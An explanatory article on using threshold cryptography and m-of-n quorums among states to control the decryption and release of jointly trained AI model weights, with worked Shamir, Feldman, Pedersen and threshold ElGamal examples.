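# Threshold cryptography and m-of-n quorums for releasing jointly trained AI model weights

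## What a joint project would lock, and against whom

Threshold cryptography divides the power to use a secret key among several parties, usually through an m-of-n quorum. Each of n members holds one share of the key. Any m of them can use the key together, but a smaller group learns nothing about it from its shares. Companies already protect digital currency and important signing keys this way. If several states trained an AI model together, the same rule would keep any one of them from opening, copying or deploying the model on its own.

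### Weights and checkpoints

Most large AI models are neural networks, programs that turn an input, such as a question, into an output through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers they multiply by are called weights. Training starts with random weights, runs the network on vast quantities of text and other data, and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve the output. The weights contain what the model has learned. The code around them is short by comparison, and much of it is public. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run or alter the model.

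During training, the software periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. A checkpoint often includes the optimiser's state, the running averages that the training procedure needs to resume where it stopped. Late in a training run, a checkpoint is nearly as valuable as the finished model, so a lock has to cover checkpoints too.

The file is large but portable. The European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) describes a competition for a model with more than 400 billion parameters, or weights. At two bytes per weight, a common format, the file would be about 800 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

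Finding those numbers is expensive, but the developer pays for it only once, and copying them costs next to nothing. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expected the largest training runs to cost billions of dollars soon and tens of billions after that. Belfield assumed that progress would keep coming mainly from more computing power, and granted that big gains in algorithms would weaken the argument based on this forecast.

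A stolen copy of the weights gives away nearly all the value of the training, though the thief still needs computers to run the model and does not get the staff, the training data or the next model. The loss is permanent, because no one can recall a copied file the way a company can cut off a customer who uses its model over the internet. Further training, at a small fraction of the original cost, can also remove the developer's safeguards.

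### Encryption, keys and signatures

Encryption uses a key, which is a secret number, to scramble a file. In symmetric encryption, the same key also unscrambles it. A typical key is 256 bits (32 bytes) long, and without it the encrypted checkpoint looks like random noise as long as the cipher remains unbroken. Nine governments can therefore agree on rules for controlling the key, which is much easier than jointly guarding every copy of an 800-gigabyte file.

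Public-key encryption uses a public key to encrypt data and a private key to decrypt it. Anyone may know the public key, because it can't decrypt anything. This suits a joint project because the training cluster can encrypt each new checkpoint without the private key, which the members would divide among themselves. The long-lived public and private pair is called the project key.

Digital signatures also use a key pair. The holder of the private key computes a short tag from a file, and anyone with the public key can check that the private key produced the tag and that the file has not changed since. While encryption controls who can read a checkpoint, a signature restricts the checkpoint's use only if someone builds machines to reject unsigned files and keeps them that way.

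### The "Intelsat for AGI" proposal

The most concrete plan for putting weights under a quorum of states is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the arrival of very capable AI. The note defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. Its template for the project is Intelsat, the treaty organisation that the United States and its partners set up in 1964 to run communications satellites.

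The plan has nine founding members. Five are the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already have arrangements for sharing secrets. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, whose place in the chip supply chain gives them leverage. The plan leaves Taiwan out of the founding group in the hope of making it easier for China to join later as an ordinary member. The members would pay for very large training runs, contract the work out to one or more AI companies, and stop training frontier models for AI research and development outside the project. Half the computing capacity would be in the United States and half in other founding countries.

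Forethought proposes that, "if technically feasible", each founding member would receive a part of the encrypted weights, and decryption would require the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or six of nine. A footnote in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of the same note, suggests Shamir's secret sharing "or a similar method". Shamir's 1979 scheme divides a secret into shares so that any m of them restore it. The plan gives no further engineering detail, and the draft treaty in its appendix has no clause on encryption. Read literally, the plan would have each member store a share of the weights themselves. Because a Shamir share is as long as the secret, every share would be as big as the model. Dividing the encryption key instead would enforce the same quorum with shares of a few dozen bytes.

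The stated purpose of dividing the key is to guard against defection by the United States, which would hold a majority of the votes on ordinary matters. Forethought gives the example of the United States taking full control of the data centres after creating AGI, and proposes kill switches for the same case. A divided key is poorly suited to that example because it protects only stored copies of the weights. A state that seized a data centre where the model was running would find the weights already decrypted inside the machines. Keeping non-member states from stealing the weights is a separate aim, which the plan leaves to strong information security.

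The author calls the note a work in progress and "almost certainly off-base in the specifics". In another footnote to the newsletter edition, the author reports growing more hesitant about the whole idea since first writing it, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI systems do what their developers intend.

No such project exists as of early December 2026, and the joint projects that do exist lean towards publishing their work. On 2 December, seven European states and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative with more than €1 billion in initial funding. The French presidency's announcement, *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), describes an open, non-profit laboratory "based on open science". The laboratory should begin work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier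 research lab*. EUROPA, the consortium that won the European Commission's competition in June, is to make its model openly available, so the weights will not need a lock.

### Five adversaries

A lock on jointly owned weights has to hold against several quite different opponents, some of whom own part of it.

| Adversary | What it has at the start | What a divided key does against it |
|---|---|---|
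| Outside thief | Hacking skill, stolen passwords, perhaps a bribed supplier | Makes a stolen checkpoint useless without m shares |
| Insider | Legitimate access to some machines, or custody of one share | Makes one custodian's share insufficient, but leaves access to running machines |
| One member acting alone | Its own share, its staff in the project, its intelligence service | Keeps stored checkpoints closed, provided m is at least two |
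| Coalition of members | Several shares | Nothing, once the coalition has m shares |
| Host state | A data centre on its soil, its own share, legal power over the operators | Protects stored checkpoints only |

Belfield assessed ordinary defences against the first two using a five-level security scale from the research institute RAND. The third level should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and the top two are meant for hostile states. By Belfield's account, no AI company had reached the third level in September 2024. That assessment is old, but it explains why a project might want a lock that still holds after an intruder has copied the file. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) points out that attackers may also try to replicate a model by sending it queries and studying the answers. Encrypting checkpoints does not prevent this.

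The threats from an insider and from a lone member can overlap in practice. A government that wants the weights for itself can recruit one of its nationals on the project's staff, which gives it that person's access in addition to its own share.

Threshold cryptography does not protect the weights from a coalition large enough to form a quorum. If any six of the nine founders can unlock the weights after a lawful vote, six can also do it in secret without one. The members can raise m to make this less likely, but that also lets a smaller group block a release, because any n − m + 1 members can prevent a quorum by refusing to take part. Blocking takes four members when the threshold is six of nine, but only two when it is eight of nine.

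Forethought's plan is meant mainly to guard against the host state, which is the hardest adversary to defend against. The host can order the operators to cooperate, keep everyone else out of the building, and spend as long as it needs attacking the hardware with laboratory equipment. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, considered well-resourced states the main threat to any agreement on AI, and warned that the AI chips of the time might not withstand them. Their fallback was physical access, such as inspectors in the data centres. Inspectors can usefully raise the alarm when a host breaks the agreement, but a government that has decided to seize the site can also expel them.

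### Four powers over the weights

"Control of the weights" runs together at least four powers, and a quorum over one of them does not bring the others with it.

Cryptography offers its strongest protection against opening a stored checkpoint, which requires decryption. In threshold decryption, each member uses its own share of the private key to compute part of the result, and nobody ever assembles the whole key. A group smaller than the threshold cannot decrypt the checkpoint even if it owns every building and disk, because the protection does not depend on any machine working as programmed.

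Anyone who has a model's decrypted weights can deploy it, which means loading the weights onto servers and letting people or other programs use them. The members can require a threshold signature, a single ordinary-looking signature that only a quorum can produce, and fit the project's servers with software that rejects any model without it. The rule then holds as long as the servers' operator can't tamper with them. Forethought lists deployment and the release of weights as separate major decisions, which is a good distinction because the members can end a deployment by switching off the servers but can't undo a release.

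Once the weights are decrypted, the model can be altered by further training without any key, and a modest amount of training can change its behaviour a great deal. A signature over the exact file exposes the change because the altered version fails the check. Servers that enforce the check will refuse the altered version, but other servers will run it. The draft treaty in Forethought's appendix sets a much higher standard, that nobody could "realistically" turn the models into unsafe ones, and neither encryption nor signatures can achieve that.

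Under a six-of-nine quorum, six governments must agree to decrypt the weights, but a blocking group of four can make every encrypted copy permanently unreadable by wiping its shares, if no backups exist. Agreed deletion is hard to verify. If all nine vote to delete a dangerous model, each has to trust that enough of the others wiped their shares, because outsiders can't tell a secretly kept share from a wiped one. Wiping shares also leaves any decrypted copy intact. Forethought's list of major decisions does not include deletion.

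### Shared model governance

Before this proposal, Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) asked in *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* whether two or more parties could train a model jointly so that every use of it, during training or afterwards, required the consent of each party. Most of the team worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They called this goal shared model governance. It amounts to an n-of-n quorum over every calculation, which is much stricter than a quorum over opening a file.

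Two known techniques could in principle provide it. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Martic and colleagues noted that several parties could share the key and so keep control of the model's use, which is close to the idea of a divided project key. Secure multiparty computation splits each number into shares and has each party compute on its own shares. Both were far too slow for large networks. Martic and colleagues put the extra computation per multiplication at more than 1,000 times for homomorphic encryption and more than 24 times for secure multiparty computation. They also proposed giving each party a different piece of the model, which requires less computation but provides weaker guarantees.

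Later work gave reasons for wanting this. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) describes partners who pool data, computing power or talent and want to secure their share of the profits, as well as a company that gives an outside body a say to prove that it follows the rules. Reuel and colleagues added the case of collaboration between state-backed institutes in different countries.

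Their survey is a fair record of how little had been shown to work by then. They found little research on splitting models for this purpose, and computing on encrypted models was still about 100 times slower than on unencrypted ones. The remaining option was confidential computing, which uses processor features meant to keep data from the machine's operator while it is in use. They called its application to shared governance hypothetical. Work has continued since, and *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), for instance, describes a design for joint training in which no participant ever has the full weights.

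Dividing the key to stored checkpoints is a much more modest aim than the 2018 goal. The members consent when somebody opens the file, but they have no cryptographic control over each later use. The advantage is that the model runs at full speed and needs only cryptography that has been in textbooks for decades.

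## How a key is split among states

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock their papers in a cabinet that opens only when six or more of them are present. With padlocks, every group of five must lack the key to at least one lock, so the cabinet needs 462 locks and each scientist carries 252 keys. The six-of-nine quorum in Forethought's plan would take 126 locks and 56 keys per member. Shamir's scheme instead gives each member a single number.

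### Shares as points on a curve

Two points determine a straight line, while one point leaves infinitely many lines possible. In the same way, three points determine a parabola, and m points determine a polynomial with m coefficients. Shamir hid the secret in such a polynomial. The person or machine that splits the secret, called the dealer, takes three steps:

1. Choose a prime number p larger than both the secret and the number of members. All the arithmetic is modulo p, which means keeping only the remainder after division by p.
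2. Pick m − 1 random numbers from 0 to p − 1 and use them as the coefficients of a polynomial whose constant term is the secret: f(x) = secret + a₁x + a₂x² + …, up to the power m − 1.
3. Give member 1 the value f(1), member 2 the value f(2), and so on.

The secret is f(0), and no member receives that point.

Suppose five members share the number 7 with a threshold of three. The dealer chooses p = 31 and draws the random numbers 5 and 2, so f(x) = 7 + 5x + 2x².

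| Member | 7 + 5x + 2x² | Share (remainder modulo 31) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 14 |
| 2 | 25 | 25 |
| 3 | 40 | 9 |
| 4 | 59 | 28 |
| 5 | 82 | 20 |

Any three members can recover the 7 by Lagrange interpolation, which finds a polynomial's value at one point from its values at others. They multiply each share by a coefficient and add the results. The coefficient for member i is the product of j/(j − i) over every other participating member j, so it depends only on who takes part.

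If members 1, 3 and 5 take part, the coefficient for member 1 is 3/2 × 5/4, or 15/8. Modulo 31, dividing by 8 is the same as multiplying by 4, because 8 × 4 = 32, which leaves a remainder of 1. So 15/8 becomes 15 × 4 = 60, which reduces to 29. The same calculation gives 22 for member 3 and 12 for member 5. The members then compute 29 × 14 + 22 × 9 + 12 × 20 = 844, which is 27 × 31 + 7, so the secret is 7. Members 1, 3 and 4 would use the coefficients 2, 29 and 1 and get the same result.

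Because 31 is prime, this system allows division by any number except zero, which makes it a finite field. A real project key would be a number of perhaps 256 bits, used with a prime of similar size, and an ordinary computer would split or recover it in well under a second.

George Blakley published a geometric scheme in the same year. Block (2026) explains it with lines and planes in *CS 594*, a university lecture course. For a threshold of three, the secret is a point in space and each share is a plane through that point. Three suitable planes meet only at the secret point, whereas two meet along a line. Shamir called this approach "somewhat less efficient", and each share does have to describe a plane instead of a single number. The later protocols that need no dealer build on Shamir's polynomials.

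### Why too few shares reveal nothing

Suppose members 1 and 3 pool their shares, 14 and 9, and try to work out the secret. The polynomial 4x + 10x² fits both shares if the secret is 0, and 8 + 14x + 23x² fits both if it is 8. Each of the 31 possible secrets has exactly one polynomial that fits both shares.

The dealer drew the coefficients at random, with every value equally likely, so none of these 31 polynomials is more probable than another. The two members therefore know no more about the secret than they did before they pooled their shares. More computing power would not help them, because even an exhaustive search would leave 31 equally likely answers. The same argument works for any threshold.

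This proof depends on two details that a careless programmer could get wrong. First, the dealer must allow coefficients to be zero. If the dealer rejected a zero in front of x², members 1 and 3 could rule out the secret 1, because the only polynomial that fits that secret and their two shares is the straight line 1 + 13x. Second, the arithmetic must use remainders. In ordinary whole numbers, member 2's share would be the secret plus 2a₁ + 4a₂. That share is odd exactly when the secret is odd, so member 2 alone could learn whether the secret is odd or even.

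The guarantee covers only the shares, not the cipher that encrypts the checkpoint.

### Dishonest dealers and false shares

Shamir's proof assumes that everyone follows the rules, but states in a joint project cannot assume this of each other. The dealer knows the secret before splitting it. If one member's security agency generated the project key and handed out the shares, that member could open every checkpoint alone. Even if it promised to delete its copy of the key, it could not prove that it had done so.

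A dealer can also hand out shares that do not belong to the same polynomial. Suppose member 4 in the example receives 29 instead of 28. Members 1, 3 and 5 still recover 7, but members 1, 3 and 4 get 8. Member 4 can't tell a bad share from a good one by looking at it, so the members might discover the fraud only when they try to open a checkpoint, perhaps years later. In a six-of-nine project, a dealer who gave bad shares to four members would leave only five good ones, so every quorum would include at least one bad share and only the dealer could open the weights.

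Members can also cheat when they submit their shares for recovery. If member 5 submits 21 instead of 20, members 1, 3 and 5 compute 19, which is useless to members 1 and 3. Member 5 knows that the lie added its coefficient, 12, to the result, so it can subtract 12 and be the only one to learn the true secret. If more than three members submit shares, they may notice that the points do not fit one parabola, but exactly three members cannot detect the lie this way because any three points fit some polynomial of the right form.

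*A Practical Scheme for Non-interactive Verifiable Secret Sharing* (Feldman, 1987) points out that a dealer's signature on each share would expose a member who altered it. But the signature would not expose a dishonest dealer, who can sign bad shares as easily as good ones.

### Verifiable secret sharing

Verifiable secret sharing lets each member check its share on arrival without learning the secret. In earlier versions the dealer had to answer questions from the members over several rounds. Feldman found a method in which only the dealer has to send anything.

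The method relies on a calculation that is easy to do but hard to reverse. It uses a second, larger prime q and a public number g whose powers modulo q repeat every p steps. Anyone can raise g to a given exponent modulo q, but recovering the exponent from the result is the discrete logarithm problem, which cryptographers assume ordinary computers cannot feasibly solve when the numbers are large enough. In the example with p = 31, suitable values are q = 311 and g = 13.

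Feldman's scheme accepts any encryption with the right algebraic structure. With powers of g, it works as follows:

1. The dealer raises g to each coefficient of the polynomial and publishes the results, called commitments. The coefficients 7, 5 and 2 give 13⁷, 13⁵ and 13², which leave 224, 270 and 169 modulo 311.
2. The dealer sends each member its share privately.
3. Member i checks that g^f(i) = C₀ × C₁^i × C₂^(i²) × … modulo q, where f(i) is its share and C₀, C₁, C₂ and so on are the commitments.

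Member 4, whose share is 28, computes 13²⁸ and gets 140. From the commitments it computes 224 × 270⁴ × 169¹⁶, which is also 140. The results match because multiplying powers of 13 adds their exponents, so the second calculation gives 13 raised to 7 + 5×4 + 2×16. That exponent is f(4), so member 4 has checked its share without learning the coefficients 7, 5 or 2. If the dealer had sent 29, the first calculation would have given 265, and member 4 could have complained at once.

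The same test works at recovery. When member 5 submits 21, the others find that 13²¹ leaves a remainder of 195, but the commitments require 15. They reject the share and ask another member for one.

Every member must have the same list of commitments, because otherwise a dealer could send each member a list made to fit a bad share. Feldman assumed a broadcast channel that delivers one message to everybody, acknowledged that this assumption was "very strong", and outlined how an agreement protocol could replace it. For nine governments, it is simpler to have their representatives compare the lists in person before accepting the shares.

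A drawback of Feldman's method is that it makes g raised to the secret public. In the toy example, anyone can find the secret from this value by trying 31 powers. At full size nobody should be able to, but the secrecy depends on the discrete logarithm problem staying hard. Shamir's original scheme doesn't need that assumption.

Pedersen (1992), in *Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing*, restored unconditional secrecy. The method adds a second public number h, chosen so that nobody knows which power of g it is. The dealer draws a second random polynomial and uses its coefficients to mask those of the first. The commitment to a coefficient s with mask t is g^s × h^t. For every possible s, exactly one t produces the published value, so the commitment reveals nothing about s even to someone with unlimited computing power.

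Each member i receives two points, s_i and t_i, one from each polynomial, so its share is twice as long. The member checks that g^(s_i) × h^(t_i) equals the same product of commitments as in Feldman's test.

Pedersen's scheme lacks Feldman's absolute guarantee against a dishonest dealer. Someone who found out which power of g equals h could produce false shares that pass the check, which even a dealer with unlimited computing power cannot do in Feldman's scheme. The difference matters when a secret must be kept for many years. A mathematical breakthrough ten years after the dealing could expose a secret shared by Feldman's method. Under Pedersen's method, the secret would stay hidden and the existing shares would remain sound, although a member could then forge its share at recovery.

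No scheme of this kind can both guarantee that no false share passes the check and keep the secret safe from members with unlimited computing power. Pedersen proved this by supposing that m − 1 members hold good shares and that no false share can pass. Any number that passes as one more member's share must then lead to the true secret. With enough computing power, the m − 1 members could try every possible number until one passed, then combine it with their own shares to recover the secret.

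Feldman's weaker secrecy matters little for a project key based on discrete logarithms, because the public key, which everyone can see, is already g raised to the private key. A symmetric key has no public half, so the choice matters more. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026), from the US standards agency, gives the example of a 256-bit key for AES, the standard symmetric cipher. Such a key is considered safe against quantum computers, but commitments to it based on elliptic curves, a common setting for discrete logarithms, would make the whole arrangement vulnerable to quantum attack.

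### Generating the key without a dealer

Verification stops a dealer from handing out bad shares, but the dealer still knows the secret. The solution is distributed key generation, in which the members create the key together and nobody ever has it whole. Pedersen (1991), in *A Threshold Cryptosystem without a Trusted Party*, achieved this by making every member a dealer of its own random number:

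1. Each member i picks a random number x_i and computes g^(x_i). It first publishes a sealed commitment to this value, and the members open the commitments only after everyone has published one. The product of the opened values is the public key.
2. Each member splits its x_i among all the members by Feldman's method, with public commitments and with a signature on every point it sends.
3. Each member checks the points it receives. If one fails, the member publishes it with the sender's signature as evidence, and stops.
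4. Each member adds up the points it received, including the one it dealt to itself. The total is its share of the private key.

This works because the sum of several polynomials is another polynomial. Its constant term is the sum of all the x_i, which is the private key. A small example with three members, a threshold of two and arithmetic modulo 31 shows the additions.

| Dealt by | Random polynomial | Sent to member 1 | Sent to member 2 | Sent to member 3 |
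|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 4 + 12x | 16 | 28 | 9 |
| Member 2 | 20 + 3x | 23 | 26 | 29 |
| Member 3 | 14 + 25x | 8 | 2 | 27 |
| Sum | 7 + 9x | 16 | 25 | 3 |

Each member sees only its own polynomial and the column of numbers sent to it. The private key is 7, but no member ever calculates the polynomial in the bottom row. Members 1 and 2 could later recover the key by combining their shares with the coefficients 2 and −1, which gives 2 × 16 − 25 = 7.

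### Bias in the key

Pedersen's protocol became the usual one, but it had a flaw. *Secure Distributed Key Generation for Discrete-Log Based Cryptosystems* (Gennaro, Jarecki, Krawczyk and Rabin, 2007) showed that an attacker who controls a few members can make some keys more likely than others. The attack works against versions in which the members expel a cheating member and continue without its contribution.

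Suppose an attacker controls two members and wants the public key to end in 0 when written in binary. The attacker waits until all the values g^(x_i) are public, then computes the key with and without the value from one of its members. If the full product ends in 0, the attacker does nothing. Otherwise, it has that member cheat openly so that the others expel the member, and the key becomes the product of the remaining values. Each product ends in 0 about half the time, so the attack raises the probability that the key ends in 0 from about 1/2 to about 3/4.

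To remove the bias, Gennaro and colleagues changed the order of the steps. The members first share their random numbers by Pedersen's masked method, which reveals nothing about the values g^(x_i). They settle all complaints and fix the list of contributors while the public key is still unknown. Each contributor then publishes its Feldman commitments, from which everyone computes the public key. If a contributor refuses at this stage, or publishes commitments that don't match the shares it dealt, the others pool their shares to recover its number and put the missing value into the product themselves, so dropping out no longer changes the key.

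A slight bias does not reveal the private key, and Gennaro and colleagues proved that the simpler protocol suffices for threshold versions of Schnorr signatures, a common type of digital signature. The corrected protocol needs more communication, which could matter to a company that creates keys frequently. A joint project would create its main key only once, so it has little reason to accept the weaker version.

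### When colluding members outnumber the honest ones

Pedersen's 1991 protocol assumes that n is at least 2m − 1. A five-of-nine quorum just meets this condition, but a threshold of six would require at least eleven members. Raising the threshold makes an existing key harder to misuse, but it can make creating the key less safe.

*REACTIVE*, by Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira, describes an attack on elections in which several trustees share the key that decrypts the votes. It examines a form of Pedersen's protocol in which the trustees publish their values directly, without first publishing sealed commitments as in the original. The last trustee to publish can therefore see everyone else's values before choosing its own. It generates a private key, computes the matching public key, divides that by the product of the other trustees' values, and publishes the result as its value. The product of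 all the values is then the public key it generated, for which it knows the private key.

The attacker does not know the random number behind its announced value, so it can't split that number honestly. But it can first choose the points it sends to the honest members, then compute commitments that match them. This works whenever there are fewer than m honest members. Under a six-of-nine quorum, four colluding members leave only five honest ones, so four states could end up with a key that is supposed to require six.

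The remedies are simple. The members can commit to all their values before anyone reveals one, or each can attach a proof that it knows the number behind its contribution. Benaloh and colleagues found that an earlier paper on election protocols had overlooked the problem and claimed security for any threshold. Belenios, a voting system that cites that paper, avoided the problem only because its software requires an additional proof. Benaloh and colleagues supplied a new security proof for the version Belenios uses.

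Most research assumes an honest majority because the honest members can then always finish the protocol. *Feldman's Verifiable Secret Sharing for a Dishonest Majority* (2024) adapts Feldman's scheme to work without one and proves the result secure. Without an honest majority, dishonest members can generally halt the protocol. This is tolerable if the members generate the key before training begins, since there are no weights to lose and they can start again.

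An attacker might also choose which participants to corrupt while the protocol is running, as an intelligence service would if it waited to see which officials it needed before recruiting them. *Adaptively Secure, Universally Composable Distributed Generation of Discrete-Logarithm Based Keys* presents a protocol that withstands such an attacker in three rounds of messages, again provided that a majority of participants are honest.

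All these protocols also depend on the software that each member runs. Benaloh and colleagues noted that election trustees typically all use the same program, often on equipment from a single supplier, and follow the instructions they are given. A corrupt program could show the trustees what they expect while leaking the secrets. If all nine states used one contractor's program, the contractor might be able to collect every share. States can avoid this more easily than local election trustees, because each can write its own implementation of the agreed protocol or have its own experts inspect a common one. Members also need private channels on which they can verify each other's identity, because an impostor who received a member's points could compute that member's share.

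As of January 2026, NIST had no standard for distributed key generation. Brandão and Peralta invited researchers to submit protocols, code and test results for public analysis, which might lead to recommendations.

### The danger of rebuilding the key

Even a perfectly generated key is at risk the first time the members rebuild it. To rebuild it by Lagrange interpolation, they must bring m shares together in one place, and whoever controls that place then has the whole key.

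Shamir's own example has this weakness. A company gives each executive a magnetic card with one share of the key that signs its cheques. A signing device reads any three cards, rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and destroys the temporary copy. Shamir observed that the device needs no protection against inspection, because it stores no secret between uses. But the executives have to trust it to destroy the key each time, because a device that kept a copy could sign any number of cheques without them.

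The loss would be greater for a joint AI project, because the project key unlocks every checkpoint encrypted under it, including any saved later. Suppose six of nine members agree to open one checkpoint and send their shares to a machine in the host state, which rebuilds the key. If the machine's operator copies the key, the host can open all the other checkpoints without asking anyone. Verifiable sharing would confirm that the six shares were genuine, and distributed key generation would have ensured that nobody knew the key before it was rebuilt, but neither protects it afterwards. Threshold decryption avoids this danger because the members never put the key together.

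## How checkpoints are encrypted and opened by a quorum

Threshold decryption works on numbers a few dozen bytes long, while a checkpoint can run to terabytes. A joint project would therefore encrypt in two layers. It would encrypt the checkpoint with a fresh symmetric key, called the data key, and then encrypt, or "wrap", the data key with the project's public key. The quorum decrypts only the wrapped key, so its work does not grow with the size of the model.

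### Writing a checkpoint

Each time the training software saves its progress, the cluster takes four steps:

1. Generate a random 256-bit data key.
2. Encrypt the checkpoint under that key with AES-256-GCM.
3. Wrap the data key under the project's public key and store the result beside the encrypted file.
4. Delete the data key, or keep it only as long as a restart might need it.

The cluster needs only the public key to wrap each checkpoint's data key, so it can write hundreds of checkpoints without contacting any member. Once the cluster deletes the unwrapped data key, opening that checkpoint takes six members under a six-of-nine rule.

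AES-256-GCM is a form of authenticated encryption, which hides data and detects changes to it. It runs the AES cipher on a counter to produce a stream of random-looking bits, and flips each bit of the file where the stream has a 1. It then computes a 128-bit tag from the key and the encrypted data. Software that reads the file recomputes the tag, which won't match the original if even one bit has been altered.

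Each use of the cipher also takes a number called a nonce, which must never repeat under the same key. If it does, an attacker can learn how the contents of the two encrypted pieces differ and may be able to forge tags. One nonce covers at most about 69 gigabytes, so a 2-terabyte checkpoint must be split into at least 30 pieces. Many machines write those pieces at the same time, so the software must give each machine either its own range of nonces or its own key.

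*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a file format for distributing confidential models. The format gives each tensor, or block of weights, its own key and nonce, then wraps those keys under one master key. The encrypted weights keep the layout of the originals, so a program can fetch and decrypt one tensor without reading the rest. In a joint project, the checkpoint's data key could serve as the master key, and the quorum would unwrap one key instead of thousands. The format leaves the names and shapes of the tensors readable, which would show a thief how the network is built. Zhu and colleagues leave protection of the master key out of their design and assume that a trustworthy server guards it, a role the quorum would fill.

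Encryption does not show who made a checkpoint. Anyone who knows the public key can encrypt a doctored model and wrap its key correctly, and the tag will match. The cluster should therefore sign each checkpoint together with its place in the sequence, so nobody can pass off a forgery or an old file as the latest checkpoint.

Encryption takes little time. In common benchmarks, one core of a recent server processor encrypts several gigabytes per second with AES-256-GCM. At 3 gigabytes per second, a single core would need about 11 minutes to encrypt a 2-terabyte checkpoint. A thousand servers that each encrypt their own 2 gigabytes would finish in less than a second, or in about four seconds with software six times slower.

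Storage is more likely to cause delays. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 504-GPU cluster, found that saving a checkpoint used on average only 16.0% of the storage system's write bandwidth. Loading one after a restart used 21.5% of the read bandwidth. Meanwhile, requests to the network file system queued up.

### Dividing the file instead of the key

Forethought's plan, read literally, has the nine founders divide the weights themselves into Shamir shares. For a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, or 2 terabytes, the nine shares would total 18 terabytes. The dealer would also need 10 terabytes of random numbers, because a threshold of six requires five random coefficients for every block of the file.

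In 1993 the cryptographer Hugo Krawczyk published a much more compact method in *Secret Sharing Made Short*. It encrypts the file with a random key, splits that key with Shamir's scheme, and divides the encrypted file into fragments using information dispersal. For a threshold of six, the software takes the encrypted file six blocks at a time and treats each group as the coefficients of a polynomial. Member i stores the polynomial's value at i. Any six values determine the coefficients, so any six members can restore the file. Each fragment is a sixth of the file, about 333 gigabytes, and comes with a 32-byte share of the key. The nine fragments total 3 terabytes.

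The saving comes from leaving out Shamir's random coefficients, which also removes unconditional secrecy. Five members who pool their fragments have five-sixths of the information in the encrypted file, and only the cipher prevents them from using it.

| | Shamir shares of the file | Krawczyk's method | Wrapped data key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each member stores | 2 TB | 333 GB and a 32-byte key share | One short share of the project key |
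| New material for members at each save | 2 TB each | 333 GB and a key share each | None |
| What fewer than six members can learn | Nothing, whatever their computing power | Nothing while the cipher holds | Nothing while the cipher and the project key hold |

Dispersal does offer some protection if somebody breaks the cipher in 20 years. Anyone who had kept a full encrypted copy could then read the whole model, while the holder of one fragment would have at most a sixth of the information. This helps against eight of the nine members, but not against the host state, whose data centre wrote the file and could have kept a full copy before sending out the fragments.

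Dispersal makes the file slower to retrieve and easier to lose. If five of the six fragments have to come from abroad over a 10-gigabit-per-second link, fetching them takes about 22 minutes. Losing any four fragments destroys the file, even if every key share survives. Dispersal makes most sense for a finished model in long-term storage. For checkpoints that a cluster writes many times a day, the members would do better to divide only the project key and store the encrypted files wherever is convenient.

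### How six shares unwrap a key

The usual way to wrap a key so that a quorum can unwrap it is ElGamal encryption, which relies on the same discrete logarithm problem as Feldman's commitments. A large quantum computer could break it, so a project would need a replacement in time. Let x be the project's private key and P = g^x its public key. To wrap a data key k, the cluster picks a random number r and stores two values:

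u = g^r and c = k × P^r

Someone who knew x could compute u^x, which equals g^(rx) and therefore P^r, and divide c by it to get k. In threshold decryption nobody knows x, but each member i has a share s_i. It computes its part of the answer:

d_i = u^(s_i)

Lagrange interpolation adds up shares multiplied by coefficients. Here the shares are exponents, so the members' parts are multiplied instead, each raised to the power of its coefficient λ_i:

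d_1^(λ_1) × d_2^(λ_2) × … = u^(λ_1 s_1 + λ_2 s_2 + …) = u^x

The shares never leave their owners, and x never exists anywhere as a number.

In the three-of-five example, the private key is 7, so the public key is 13⁷, or 224 modulo 311. Suppose the data key is 49 and the cluster picks r = 4. It stores u = 13⁴ = 260 and c = 49 × 224⁴ = 18, both modulo 311. Members 1, 3 and 5 then take part in decryption.

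| Member | Share | Part, 260^share | Coefficient | Part raised to the coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 7 | 29 | 146 |
| 3 | 9 | 270 | 22 | 234 |
| 5 | 20 | 243 | 12 | 24 |

The product of the last column is 140 modulo 311. Dividing 18 by 140 gives 49, because 49 × 140 leaves a remainder of 18 when divided by 311.

A real k would be a random number of at least 256 bits, and its hash (a short fingerprint computed with a fixed formula) would serve as the AES key. Brandão and Peralta call such key derivation "threshold-unfriendly" because members who held only shares of k would have to compute the hash jointly. If one machine receives k, it can compute the hash by itself.

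### Proving that a part is correct

A member could submit a false part to sabotage an opening it opposes. If member 5 used 21 instead of its share of 20, the combination would yield 169 instead of 49. The checkpoint's tag would not match, so everyone would know the opening had failed, but not who caused it.

Each member therefore attaches a proof that it used its true share. Everyone can compute P_i = g^(s_i) from the commitments that the members published when they created the key. The member has to show that the exponent linking g to P_i is the same one that links u to d_i, without revealing it:

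1. The member picks a random number w and computes A = g^w and B = u^w.
2. It hashes A, B and the other public values to get a number e.
3. It computes z = w + e × s_i and sends A, B and z with its part.
4. The recipient recomputes e and checks that g^z = A × P_i^e and u^z = B × d_i^e.

A member that used a different exponent would fail one of these checks, except with negligible probability. The random w hides the share inside z. The proofs prevent a member from spoiling the result while pretending to cooperate, though it can still refuse to take part.

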